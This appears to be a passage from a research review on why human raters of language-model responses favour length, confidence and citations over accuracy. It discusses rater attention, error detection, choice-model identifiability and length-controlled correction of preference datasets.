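The recordings show that raters don't always read every sentence, so they can't always be weighing everything in a response. They may still weigh everything they do read and stop when reading more is unlikely to change their minds. The recordings also support the view that raters ignore some attributes, but mainly attributes that depend on details late in the text.

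A rough calculation shows how much of the weight on accuracy could disappear in this way. Suppose again that raters choose the accurate response 88% of the time when they see the error in the other one, and at random when they don't. If they pass over 16% of the text and the error is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the accurate response wins

$$0.84 \times 0.88 + 0.16 \times 0.50 = 82\%$$

of the time. If they notice only errors in the 55% of words on which they dwell, it wins 71% of the time. Either way, an analyst would still find a clear preference for accuracy. For responses as short as those in PreferRead, a weight near zero would need some further explanation, such as raters not recognising the error or not minding it. With much longer responses, raters might reach the error so seldom that partial reading would be explanation enough, but nobody has recorded how far they get.

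An ordered rule could also lead raters to stop early. Someone who rejects refusals before considering anything else needs to read only the first sentence of a refusal. But a rater who weighs all attributes together would also stop there if nothing later in the response could make up for the refusal. Raters in PreferRead went back and forth between the two responses in about 18% of comparisons, which suggests that they didn't always decide on the first attribute they noticed. They could have been comparing the responses one attribute at a time, though, or weighing several together.

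Workers in IFLLM concentrated on the early part of long responses, which gives some support to the view that raters simplify when there is more to read. But this shows only a change in how they read. Chang and colleagues did not test whether length or formatting also influenced workers' choices more when the responses were long.

A rater who stops reading halfway can still judge length, layout, tone, refusals, the accuracy of the opening claims, and usually whether the response addresses the question. But they can't tell whether the end contradicts the beginning, whether the response repeats itself later, or whether a calculation reaches the right result.

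Stopping early can also favour the longer response. Suppose one response has 200 words, another has 400, and both contain one error per 100 words. A rater who reads only the first 200 words of each will read two errors in each, although the longer response contains four. Similarly, if neither response mentions a side effect in its first 200 words, the rater knows that the shorter one omits it, but the longer one may mention it later.

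## Whether raters overlook errors, tolerate them or fail to detect them

A rater who reads every sentence of a response can still choose it despite a serious error. They may overlook the false claim without thinking about it, recognise it and not mind, or consider it carefully and believe it. Experiments that ask raters about errors directly, or help them check facts, give some idea of which happens most.

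### Which errors lower a response's score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts. One group of Prolific workers marked each text for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claiming to be a person or to do things a chatbot can't, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring the requested format, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting information in the prompt, and self-contradiction. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

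The researchers then estimated how many points each error cost:

$$\text{score} = b_0 - b_1 e_1 - b_2 e_2 - \dots - b_{10} e_{10},$$

where $e_k$ is 1 if the text contains error $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. They used Lasso, a type of regression that penalises large weights and sets small ones to exactly zero. Six of the ten errors lowered the score. Refusals cost the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt cost much less.

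The four errors with no weight were also the rarest, so this result doesn't show that raters tolerate them. In the usual form of Lasso, with the penalty that Hosking and colleagues chose, an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the score by about a full point to get any weight. But the penalty doesn't explain why refusals outweighed factual errors. Refusals occurred in about 2% of texts and factual errors in 6%, so the penalty should have reduced the weight of refusals more.

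Raters may have cared about factual errors but failed to detect them. The workers who marked errors had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Those who gave overall scores had no such instruction and earned half as much per pair, so they had less reason to look anything up. Even the workers who marked errors agreed with each other less about factual errors than about any other type.

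Workers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but did not make its facts less accurate. Workers still marked more factual errors and contradictions in these texts, perhaps because a bad first impression affected their other judgements.

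*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in crowd ratings of summaries. The crowd's scores did not distinguish between coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On consistency, the crowd's agreement with experts was −0.35, compared with 0.65 for the language model Gemma 3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

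### Confident responses seem more accurate

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer assertively and persuasively, to sound cautious and unsure, to use complex language, or to use simple language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, this time in 1,500 texts.

Because the instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves and treated their own labels as the expert standard. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of texts when the model had to sound unsure.

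| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

In ordinary texts, crowdworkers reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did, and in assertive texts about a tenth as often. They reported the most errors in cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A text's complexity made little difference to how often crowdworkers reported errors. Each of the researchers' figures rests on about 60 texts, so the differences among those figures are uncertain, but the gap between the researchers' figures and the crowdworkers' is large.

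None of the simple explanations fits this result. The workers were asked whether each text contained a factual error, not which text they preferred, so they can't have been indifferent to accuracy or have put confidence first. They seem to have relied partly on the text's tone to decide.

A small extension of the choice model shows what this does to the estimated weights. Let $a$ and $c$ be the differences in accuracy and confidence between two responses. Suppose that the rater perceives a difference in accuracy of $qa + hc$, where $q$ is how well they detect errors and $h$ is how far they take confidence as a sign of accuracy. If they value perceived accuracy at $\beta$, then

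$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta q\,a + \beta h\,c .$$

With $\beta$ = 2, $q$ = 0.2 and $h$ = 0.3, the rater puts a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on confidence, despite not valuing confidence for its own sake. If the rater cared twice as much about accuracy, both weights would double. Telling raters that accuracy is important could therefore make confident responses win more often, unless it also led them to check more facts.

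This early evidence came from models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, and the cautious instruction changed the length of the texts as well as their tone. Later work supports the same conclusion. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted the same answer more when it came with a longer explanation, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about confidence to languages other than English.

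Both assertiveness and length can mislead raters. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and an internal measure of the model's certainty. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), longer answers contain a smaller share of correct claims because models add more speculative details.

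### Attributes that are hard to judge

People can also give an attribute little weight because they don't know what level of it is good. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the like-new dictionary tended to offer more.

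Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries is hard to evaluate without a comparison, so it has little influence on people who see only one dictionary.

In another of his experiments, 202 students priced CD players. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion means better sound, but only some learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average offers.

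| What students saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with range | $222 | $177 |

Among students who saw only one player, those who didn't know the range offered $44 more for the player with worse sound, while those who knew it offered $45 more for the one with better sound. Knowing the range presumably let students act on a preference they already had, rather than making them care more about sound.

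The comparison with model responses is inexact because Hsee's students could see the distortion rating and only lacked a standard to judge it by, whereas a rater who reads a wrong dose sees nothing that marks it as wrong. Showing two responses side by side therefore helps more with some attributes than with others. A rater who can't judge whether 300 words is long can easily see that it is longer than 150. If the responses give two different doses, the rater can infer that at least one response is wrong, but not which one.

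Pairwise comparison may increase the influence of length relative to accuracy. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared documents in pairs and also scored documents against detailed rubrics. A pairwise comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, and rubric scoring took a median of 4.73 minutes. The lawyers were better at identifying the stronger document when they compared pairs, perhaps partly because it was usually the longer one.

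### Making accuracy easier to check

If raters receive a reliable fact-check of both responses, its effect on the weight they give each attribute should depend on why accuracy had so little influence before.

| Why accuracy had little weight | Weight on accuracy | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters don't care about it | Stays low | Stays the same |
| Raters miss errors and take confidence as a sign of accuracy | Rises | Falls |
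| Raters miss errors and also enjoy confident prose | Rises | Falls only partly, or stays the same |

No study described here has given a fact-check to randomly chosen raters and then estimated both weights from their preferences. Such a study would need a control, because highlighting an error both makes it easier to detect and draws attention to accuracy. The control could be a third group that sees equally prominent marks on something trivial, such as spelling.

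Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people on Prolific judge whether individual sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. They had nothing else to judge and could search the web, but they were right only 75.1% of the time. People evidently miss many errors even when they are looking for them.

The researchers then tested different kinds of help on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw search results and quotations from relevant websites. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear overall gain.

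Practice seems to have helped more. In a later round, with a more experienced pool of raters, those without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made these raters less accurate.

Features that make an answer easier to check can also make people trust it more. In *HoT* (2025), people verified answers to arithmetic and reading problems. Highlighting the supporting facts cut the time they took by nearly 25%, but also made them more inclined to believe the answer was correct. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that citations tended to raise the perceived accuracy of correct claims. A rater who reacts to the citation alone would trust false claims more too.

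Sources help more if people open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with a study of 16 people who used ChatGPT to answer factual and reasoning questions. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, they initially accepted it in 9 of 13 cases, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. Across the whole study, participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. People who check sources may be more careful in other ways, but providing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers in the larger controlled experiment that followed.

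These studies measure what people believe, but raters could prefer an answer they know is wrong. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, come closer to measuring preference. They generated pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer from each pair. Three non-expert raters judged every pair and, on average, called 18% of them ties. When they didn't call a tie, they chose the answer without planted errors 76.83% of the time.

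That corresponds to a weight of about 1.2, somewhat more than the 0.99 for long responses in MultiPref. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first depends on how many errors the researchers planted and how obvious those errors were. Still, raters who didn't care about accuracy, or could never detect errors, would have chosen the accurate answer only about half the time.

### Experts and ordinary users

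Experts should be better at detecting errors in their own field, so comparing them with other raters is another way to separate raters' ability to detect errors from their preferences. Two websites modelled on Chatbot Arena allow a rough comparison. Anyone could vote on Search Arena, which compares models that search the web. On SciArena, most of the early votes came from 102 trained researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, who compared answers about scientific literature. The table gives weights from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

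| Attribute | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Citations that don't support the claim | 0.273 | −0.154 |

(The last row covers irrelevant citations on Search Arena, and irrelevant or contradicting ones on SciArena.)

Search Arena users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. They are unlikely to have wanted irrelevant citations, so they probably took the presence of a citation as a sign of reliability without opening it. Researchers who voted on SciArena favoured citations that supported the claim and penalised those that didn't, and length had less than half as much weight in their votes. One would expect this if expertise makes accuracy easier to judge and visible cues less necessary.

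But the sites differ in more than their raters. SciArena strips most formatting and gives both models the same retrieved papers, and its users ask different kinds of questions. The kind of question alone can greatly change the weight on length. On Search Arena, that weight falls to 0.156 when users want to look up a single fact. Such answers may be easier to check, or users may want them to be short.

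Expertise also doesn't reliably remove the preference for length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reanalyses 12,249 SciArena votes and finds no clear effect of length after accounting for citations and the amount of unique content in each response. In ResearchQA, however, where the raters had PhDs or were studying for them, a one standard deviation increase in relative length raised a response's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. Raters in both datasets had access to the cited sources. The ResearchQA estimate uses only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models, so it may partly reflect which model was better.

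Citations can also impress evaluators of scientific answers. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes votes in which a large gap in the number of citations was almost decisive, and answers citing a few well-chosen papers often lost to answers citing many.

### The reasons raters give

When raters explain their choices, they often mention signs of reliability. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) asked people why they preferred fact-checking articles that, unknown to them, a language model had written. They called the articles focused, objective, professional, easy to follow and calm. By "professional" they partly meant that the articles cited reputable sources and compared what several organisations had said.

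Raters on X gave similar reasons for rating notes that correct misleading posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), they tagged notes written by a language model as citing good sources 58.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for human-written notes on the same posts. The tags don't show whether raters opened the sources and found that they supported the note, or only thought the links looked respectable.

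Such answers suggest that people care about reliability, which makes it less likely that they knowingly tolerate errors. They are much weaker evidence that people can detect errors. A rater who trusts a response because it sounds confident will honestly say that they chose it for its accuracy. People can also be wrong about what influenced their choices, like the Sydney drivers who said they ignored tolls but still responded to them.

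Asking raters about errors can also change their overall judgements. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from workers who had just checked each text for errors. These scores were more closely related to nearly every type of error than the scores from workers who had judged only overall quality. Checking may have led workers to notice errors they would otherwise have missed, or to give more weight to errors they would have noticed anyway.

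## What choice data can and cannot tell apart

All four explanations can account for a dataset in which the longer response wins 73% of the time, but they make different predictions about individual raters and particular kinds of pairs.

| Observation | Raters weigh everything | Raters ignore some attributes | Raters decide on one attribute first | Raters simplify hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
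| Spread across raters | Small, unless tastes differ | Some raters have zero weight on an attribute that others use | Some raters nearly always choose the longer response | Small on easy pairs, possibly larger on hard ones |
| Longer response contains more and more errors | It wins less and less often | No effect on raters who ignore accuracy | No effect on raters who put length first | It loses quickly on easy pairs, slowly on hard ones |
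| Same rater judges the same pair twice | Choices change when the responses are close in value | Choices change when only ignored attributes differ | Choices rarely change | Choices change more on hard pairs, unless length decides them |
| Pull of length, relative to accuracy, as pairs get harder | Stays the same | Stays the same if raters always ignore the same attributes | Stays the same | Grows |
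| Preference cycles in one rater's choices | Only by chance | Only by chance | Possible if the rule has a threshold | Possible if the rater switches attributes between pairs |

These predictions apply to raters who behave in only one of the four ways. Variation across raters is weak evidence by itself, because tastes differ and a weak preference can look like non-attendance. When *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) allowed for 2,048 classes of traveller, waiting time was the only attribute that any travellers still seemed to ignore.

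### Ten choices from one rater

Suppose that one response in every pair is much longer, that the two are otherwise equally good, and that raters choose the longer one 73% of the time. Every rater could be choosing the longer response with probability 0.73. Or 46% of raters could always be choosing it while the rest choose at random, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. If each rater makes only one choice, both cases produce the same distribution of choices, however many raters there are.

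Ten choices per rater make the difference obvious. The chance that a rater picks the longer response all ten times is

$$0.73^{10} = 4\% \quad\text{in the uniform pool, and}\quad 0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5^{10} = 46\% \quad\text{in the split pool.}$$

With 227 raters, as in MultiPref, about 10 would have a perfect record in the uniform pool and about 105 in the split pool.

With enough raters, two judgements of the same pair from each rater would suffice to tell the pools apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two different raters disagree with how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. It proves that the gap between these rates measures how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. In both pools, two different raters disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Raters in the uniform pool also change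 their own answers 39% of the time, but those in the split pool do so only 27% of the time on average, because the raters who always choose the longer response never change theirs.

Saravanan and colleagues also prove that anonymous votes without a tie option show only the average preference. An even split could mean that everyone's preference changes from one occasion to the next, that two groups have firm and opposite preferences, or that nobody has a preference but had to pick anyway. Asking the same raters again would identify the groups with firm preferences, and a tie option would identify the people with none. The proof assumes that raters don't remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

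Ten choices are too few to distinguish a rater who always chooses the longer response from one who does so 97% of the time. The second rater would choose the longer response all ten times in 74% of cases, and all 80 times in 9%. Even when a rater always chooses the longer response, their choices don't reveal how strongly they prefer length. In the model that Ferrara and colleagues fitted to MultiPref, the length term for such a rater has no finite estimate, because a larger value always fits slightly better.

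### Default, attention and true difference

Knowing who made each choice shows how raters differ, but not why any one of them chose as they did. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies this problem with a model based on the theory of costly attention. The log-odds of choosing response A over response B are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + b\,\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference, or how much better A would seem to someone who had taken in everything relevant. The attention multiplier $b$ is zero if none of that difference affects the choice, and increases as more of it does. The default $\eta$ is a tendency to choose A for other reasons, such as its position on the screen or its format. All three can vary from pair to pair.

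A vote can be close to 50–50 because the responses are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that raters seldom notice. The Bradley-Terry model represents both cases as a small difference in quality.

Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three quantities, and the proof is short. Take any true difference and any level of attention, and set the default to whatever is left over:

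$$\eta = \log\frac{P}{1-P} - b\,\Delta .$$

The model now reproduces the observed choices exactly. For example, a longer response that wins 73% of the time has log-odds of 0.99, which fits all of these descriptions:

| What raters do | Default | Attention | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| See that the longer response is better | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Choose by length without weighing the content | 0.99 | 0 | Any value |
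| Favour length, and partly notice that the longer response is worse | 1.99 | 0.5 | −2 |

With more votes, we could estimate the 0.99 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which of the three rows is correct. If we assume that the default is zero, we can tell which response is better, but not by how much. A true difference of 1 with attention of 0.99 gives the same votes as a true difference of 10 with attention of 0.099. The proof is similar to Ferrara and colleagues' proof that votes can't separate a bias shared by all raters from real value, but adds attention as another unknown.

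Low attention also makes each vote less informative. Suppose one response is better by 1 and there is no default. By Xing's lower bound, an analyst who already knows how attentive raters are needs at least 4 votes to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error when attention is 1, and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

### How a fitted ranking can reverse

Differences in attention can also make the Bradley-Terry model rank responses wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The table uses one of the settings for which the result holds.

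| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

If raters judge each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first, although A is the best response and beats both B and C. The model gives B a high score because B beats C so often, and it cannot account for this comparison being easier to judge. For instance, B and C might be nearly identical except for an obvious mistake in C, while A is organised so differently that raters struggle to compare it with either.

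### The cycle test

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. In this example, the sum is 2.4 but the observed value is 0.4, so the total around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A is 2.0 instead of zero. Xing proves that scores can represent a set of log-odds exactly only if the total around every cycle is zero.

This test is stricter than looking for preference cycles, where B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. The majorities in the example rank the responses consistently but still fail the test.

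Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as an item. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties, then removed pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, and kept the largest connected group. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Some of this is sampling noise, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets of the same size in which the Bradley-Terry model was true. The figure averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of them. If the model were true, the probability of a figure of at least 4.2% would be 0.008.

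The failure is real but small. Using scores instead of the actual log-odds loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or 0.0013 after a correction for noise. For comparison, a fair coin flip contains one bit. The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted a tie as half a win for each model, the probability rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer statistically clear once the data included pairs with few votes.

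If limited attention caused the excess, the excess should be largest where answers are hard to check. It was largest for coding prompts, where the observed rate was 8.1% and the rate expected from noise was 4.5%, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics, where answers can also be hard to check.

### Other causes of cycles

Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of raters value responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half ignore the attribute that distinguishes the responses and choose at random. Each rater fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69%, and A beats C 74%. The corresponding log-odds are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05, so the total around the cycle is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55.

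Mixed pools can also produce preference cycles. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) shows that a majority-vote model with three dimensions can generate cycles of any length and strength. A single rater can also produce a cycle by using a semiorder. More generally, Cattelan notes that choices can form systematic cycles when different aspects of the options prevail in different comparisons.

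An individual rater's preference cycles would be more informative than the total pooled across raters. In Xing's model, differences in attention can't make a rater favour the worse response unless there is also a default, so they can't create a preference cycle by themselves. A rater who kept repeating the same cycle would more likely be using a semiorder, or have defaults that change from pair to pair.

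Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the pairs on which the Bradley-Terry model fails, using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. They let the scale depend on how closely two models are related:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = k\,(s_a - s_b),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the models' scores and $k$ is 1 for unrelated models. The estimate of $k$ was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct contests, while their results against other models imply 60.3%.

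Near-copies are thus easier to tell apart than we would expect from their scores. Bakshi and colleagues treat this as evidence against limited attention, because they think the theory predicts that choices between similar responses will look less decisive. The finding is evidence against that version of the theory. But Xing's model doesn't specify which pairs get more attention, and raters may well find it easier to compare two answers that differ in only a few places. Shubatt and Yang's work on trade-offs also suggests that near-copies are easier to compare, because choosing between them involves less of a trade-off.

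Voters declared ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Apparently they either saw no difference or agreed fairly well on which answer was better.

In a newer set of votes, scores predicted the winner less sharply when the two models' answers differed a lot in length, an effect that regressions on length don't capture. Each standard deviation in the length gap multiplied $k$ by 0.92. Length may decide some of these votes regardless of which model is better, as a length-first rule would imply. Or long and short answers may have different strengths, so that voters who weigh everything disagree about which is better.

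The votes can't show whether near-copies are easier for each voter to compare or whether the effect comes from pooling voters with different tastes. An experiment with language models as judges suggests that pooling over prompts can affect the result. Bakshi and colleagues had four models choose among three answers and found that adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer. The shift in log-odds was 0.10 when they pooled the prompts but only 0.03, and not clearly different from zero, when they compared choices within each prompt.

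### What published results can test

No published study appears to have fitted the non-attendance, lexicographic or complexity models from choice research to people's preferences between language-model responses. Bakshi and colleagues' variable scale comes closest to a complexity model, but it depends on how similar two language models are, not on how hard their responses are to read or check.

Other methods estimate a single number for each rater. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives each user a level of attentiveness, from random labelling to full attention. That level applies to the whole comparison, so it can't describe a rater who always notices length but never checks facts. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each rater in MultiPref and found that most were reliable, but it discounted the choices of a substantial minority. Those raters may have been careless, but raters with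 unusual tastes or a different decision rule could also look unreliable.

There is good evidence that choice data can show how raters' biases differ if it records who made each choice. Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 raters with known biases toward names in the signature of a response. The biases their method estimated correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98 for two kinds of name. When they shuffled the raters' identities, the correlations fell to 0.12 and −0.16. The simulated raters followed the same model that the method assumes, so real raters' biases would probably be harder to estimate.

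There is little evidence on how often raters repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". A difference in this direction would be expected if choices are noisier when the responses are close in value.

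A rater who followed a strict ordered rule and perceived the attributes the same way each time would hardly ever change their answer, so few of these people can have done both throughout. Like the 73%, the 68% has more than one possible explanation. Everyone might have had an 80% chance of choosing their usual favourite (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or 36% of the choices might have been completely stable and the rest random (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68).

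The published results provide even less evidence about how raters choose as the accuracy gap between responses grows. Hosking and colleagues recorded whether a text contained a factual error, not how many it had, so their result can't show whether enough errors would outweigh a rater's preference for length. No one has published an estimate of how the weight raters give to length, relative to accuracy, changes as the same comparison becomes harder.

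### Datasets with many choices per rater

MultiPref is the best public dataset for the ten-choice test because it identifies its raters, and a typical one made roughly 80 relevant choices, leaving out ties and pairs of similar length. (*Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts 189 raters instead of 227, which would mean more choices from each.)

A chart of how often each rater chose the longer response would easily distinguish a uniform pool from a split one. In a uniform pool, nearly all raters would have chosen it between 50 and 66 times out of 80. In a split pool, 46% would have chosen it all 80 times, and most of the others between 31 and 49 times. The real pool is probably somewhere between the two, and because raters saw different pairs, an analyst would have to allow for differences in quality.

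According to *ResponseRank*, MultiPref also records whether each preference was clear or slight, and how long the judgement took. These records could help identify hard comparisons. But four different people judged each pair, so the data contain no repeated choices by the same rater. Ghafouri and colleagues say most widely used preference datasets also lack repeated choices, and suggest repeating only a small subset of items to keep the expense down.

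PRISM has more raters but is much less suitable for studying length. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every score from its 1,500 participants to the person who gave it and to their survey answers about their values and the model behaviour they want. Some participants rated identical responses more than once. However, *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the developers told the models to keep their responses under 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

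Raters in HelpSteer2, another public dataset, averaged about 75 examples each. That would be plenty for the ten-choice test, but only if the records link each judgement to a rater. Community Alignment identifies its raters, but its responses are fairly uniform in style. The datasets that record reading behaviour have few choices per person: ten in PreferRead, about 12 in IFLLM and at most 30 in OASST-ETC.

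### An experiment that would decide

Researchers would have to vary length, formatting and accuracy independently, and have each rater judge many pairs, to choose between the explanations. They could write each answer in a short and a long version, as prose and as a list, and with zero, two, four or eight planted errors, for 16 versions per prompt. Formatting would vary at random across the pairs, and raters could declare a tie.

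The following plan has 160 judgements per rater. With 200 raters it would need 32,000 judgements, fewer than MultiPref contains.

| Pairs | Judgements per rater | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter response has no errors, longer one has 0, 2, 4 or 8 | 40 | Whether enough errors outweigh length |
| Equal length, only one response has errors | 20 | Whether the rater uses accuracy at all |
| Shorter response has no errors, longer one has 0, 2, 4 or 8, and both include the same 500 words of correct background | 40 | Whether length counts for more when there is more to read |
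| Three responses to one prompt, in all three pairings | 30 | Whether the rater's preferences form cycles |
| Repeats of earlier pairs several days later, with the sides swapped | 30 | Whether the rater chooses consistently |

The ten-choice test distinguishes raters much better when the longer response is clearly worse, as in the ten pairs where it contains eight errors. A rater who weighs both length and accuracy, with a weight of 0.99 on length and −0.5 on each error, would choose the longer response about 5% of the time and would almost never choose it in all ten pairs. A rater who puts length first would choose it every time. A rater who ignores accuracy but gives length the same weight would choose it about seven times.

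Missed errors could still lead to the same choices as an ordered rule or indifference. Researchers should record what raters read, using an interface like the one in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, and place the errors at known points in the text. After raters have made all their choices, including the repeats, researchers could ask them whether particular claims were true. Asking earlier might teach raters to look for errors. If a rater read a false claim, knew it was false and chose the response anyway, the choice could not be due to skipping the claim or missing the error.

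Response times would help too. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but the response time gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Sensitivity to the same difference also varied sixfold between people.

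The time raters take to choose is harder to interpret with text, because long responses take longer to read even when the choice is easy. The blurred interface also slows reading, so half of the raters should see ordinary text. Researchers could then check whether recording how people read changes what they choose.

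## What each explanation implies for correcting a dataset

Developers who suspect that longer responses win too often in their dataset can adjust the votes statistically, discount some of the raters, or collect new votes with a different task. Which of these helps depends on why the longer responses won.

Suppose that the longer of two equally accurate responses wins 73% of the time in two datasets. In the first, raters also give accuracy a weight of 2, so if an analyst removes the effect of length, an accurate response still beats an inaccurate one 88% of the time. In the second, raters look only at length, so after the same correction every pair comes out at 50%, and the analyst can't tell from the votes which response is better.

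| Why longer responses win | What removing length does | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Raters value length, or the content it makes room for | Discards a real preference | Nothing, or a correction aimed only at padding |
| Raters take length as a sign of content they haven't read | Leaves little information about quality | Making the content easier to read and check |
| Raters decide on length first | Leaves only the votes on pairs of similar length | Pairing responses of similar length |
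| Raters fall back on length when comparisons are hard | Leaves good information only from easy pairs | Making the hard comparisons easier |

### Estimating the result at equal length

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise a model's score just by telling it to write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated how often a model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Like style control on Chatbot Arena, their method adds length to a logistic regression:

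$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x .$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$, and the $\theta$ terms are the two models' general strengths. The terms $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The last term allows for instructions that are unusually hard for the baseline. Because tanh flattens out, a length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two counts as 0.96.

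After fitting the regression, the analyst sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, writes answers one standard deviation longer, and has a $\phi_m$ of 1. Its win rate is 68% before the correction and 50% after.

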